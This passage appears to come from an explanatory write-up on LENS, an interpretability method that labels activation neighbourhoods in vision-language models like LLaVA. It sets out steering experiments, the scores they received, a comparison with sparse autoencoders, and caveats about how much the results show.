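A vision-language model receives the 25 image patches and text snippets that fit a neighbourhood best and writes a one-sentence description. Because it doesn't choose from a fixed vocabulary, it can describe things that no word list contains, but it can also write something plausible and wrong. For example, it labelled one mixed neighbourhood in LLaVA "Space exploration and launch activities". The text snippets there mention a rocket, a tennis player and a pop artist, each followed by the word "launches", so "Launching" might be a better description,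 at least of the text.

Kachko and colleagues tested the labels by steering. They moved a layer's vectors part of the way towards a neighbourhood's centre,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the label and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. When they steered image tokens in LLaVA's early layer towards neighbourhoods made up mostly of image tokens, the median was 1.31. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.23. Moving image tokens towards neighbourhoods of mostly text worked nearly as well, at 1.24.

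Human raters agreed fairly well with the model's ratings (a correlation of about 0.73). Across 80 outputs, the human raters' median scores were 1.64 for LENS, 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt and 0.31 for the autoencoder.

The results are impressive, but they don't show that most LENS labels are accurate. A language model chose the neighbourhoods because their labels were concrete, varied and likely to be easy to recognise in the output, and each score uses the value of α that worked best. Steering was also much less reliable in the late layers. The gap between LENS and the autoencoders may come partly from how each method steers. With α at 0.8, LENS replaces most of the original vector with an average of real ones, whereas the autoencoder adds a direction to the original vector. Moving the vectors towards the average of an autoencoder feature's top examples would show how much of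 the gap comes from the neighbourhoods themselves.
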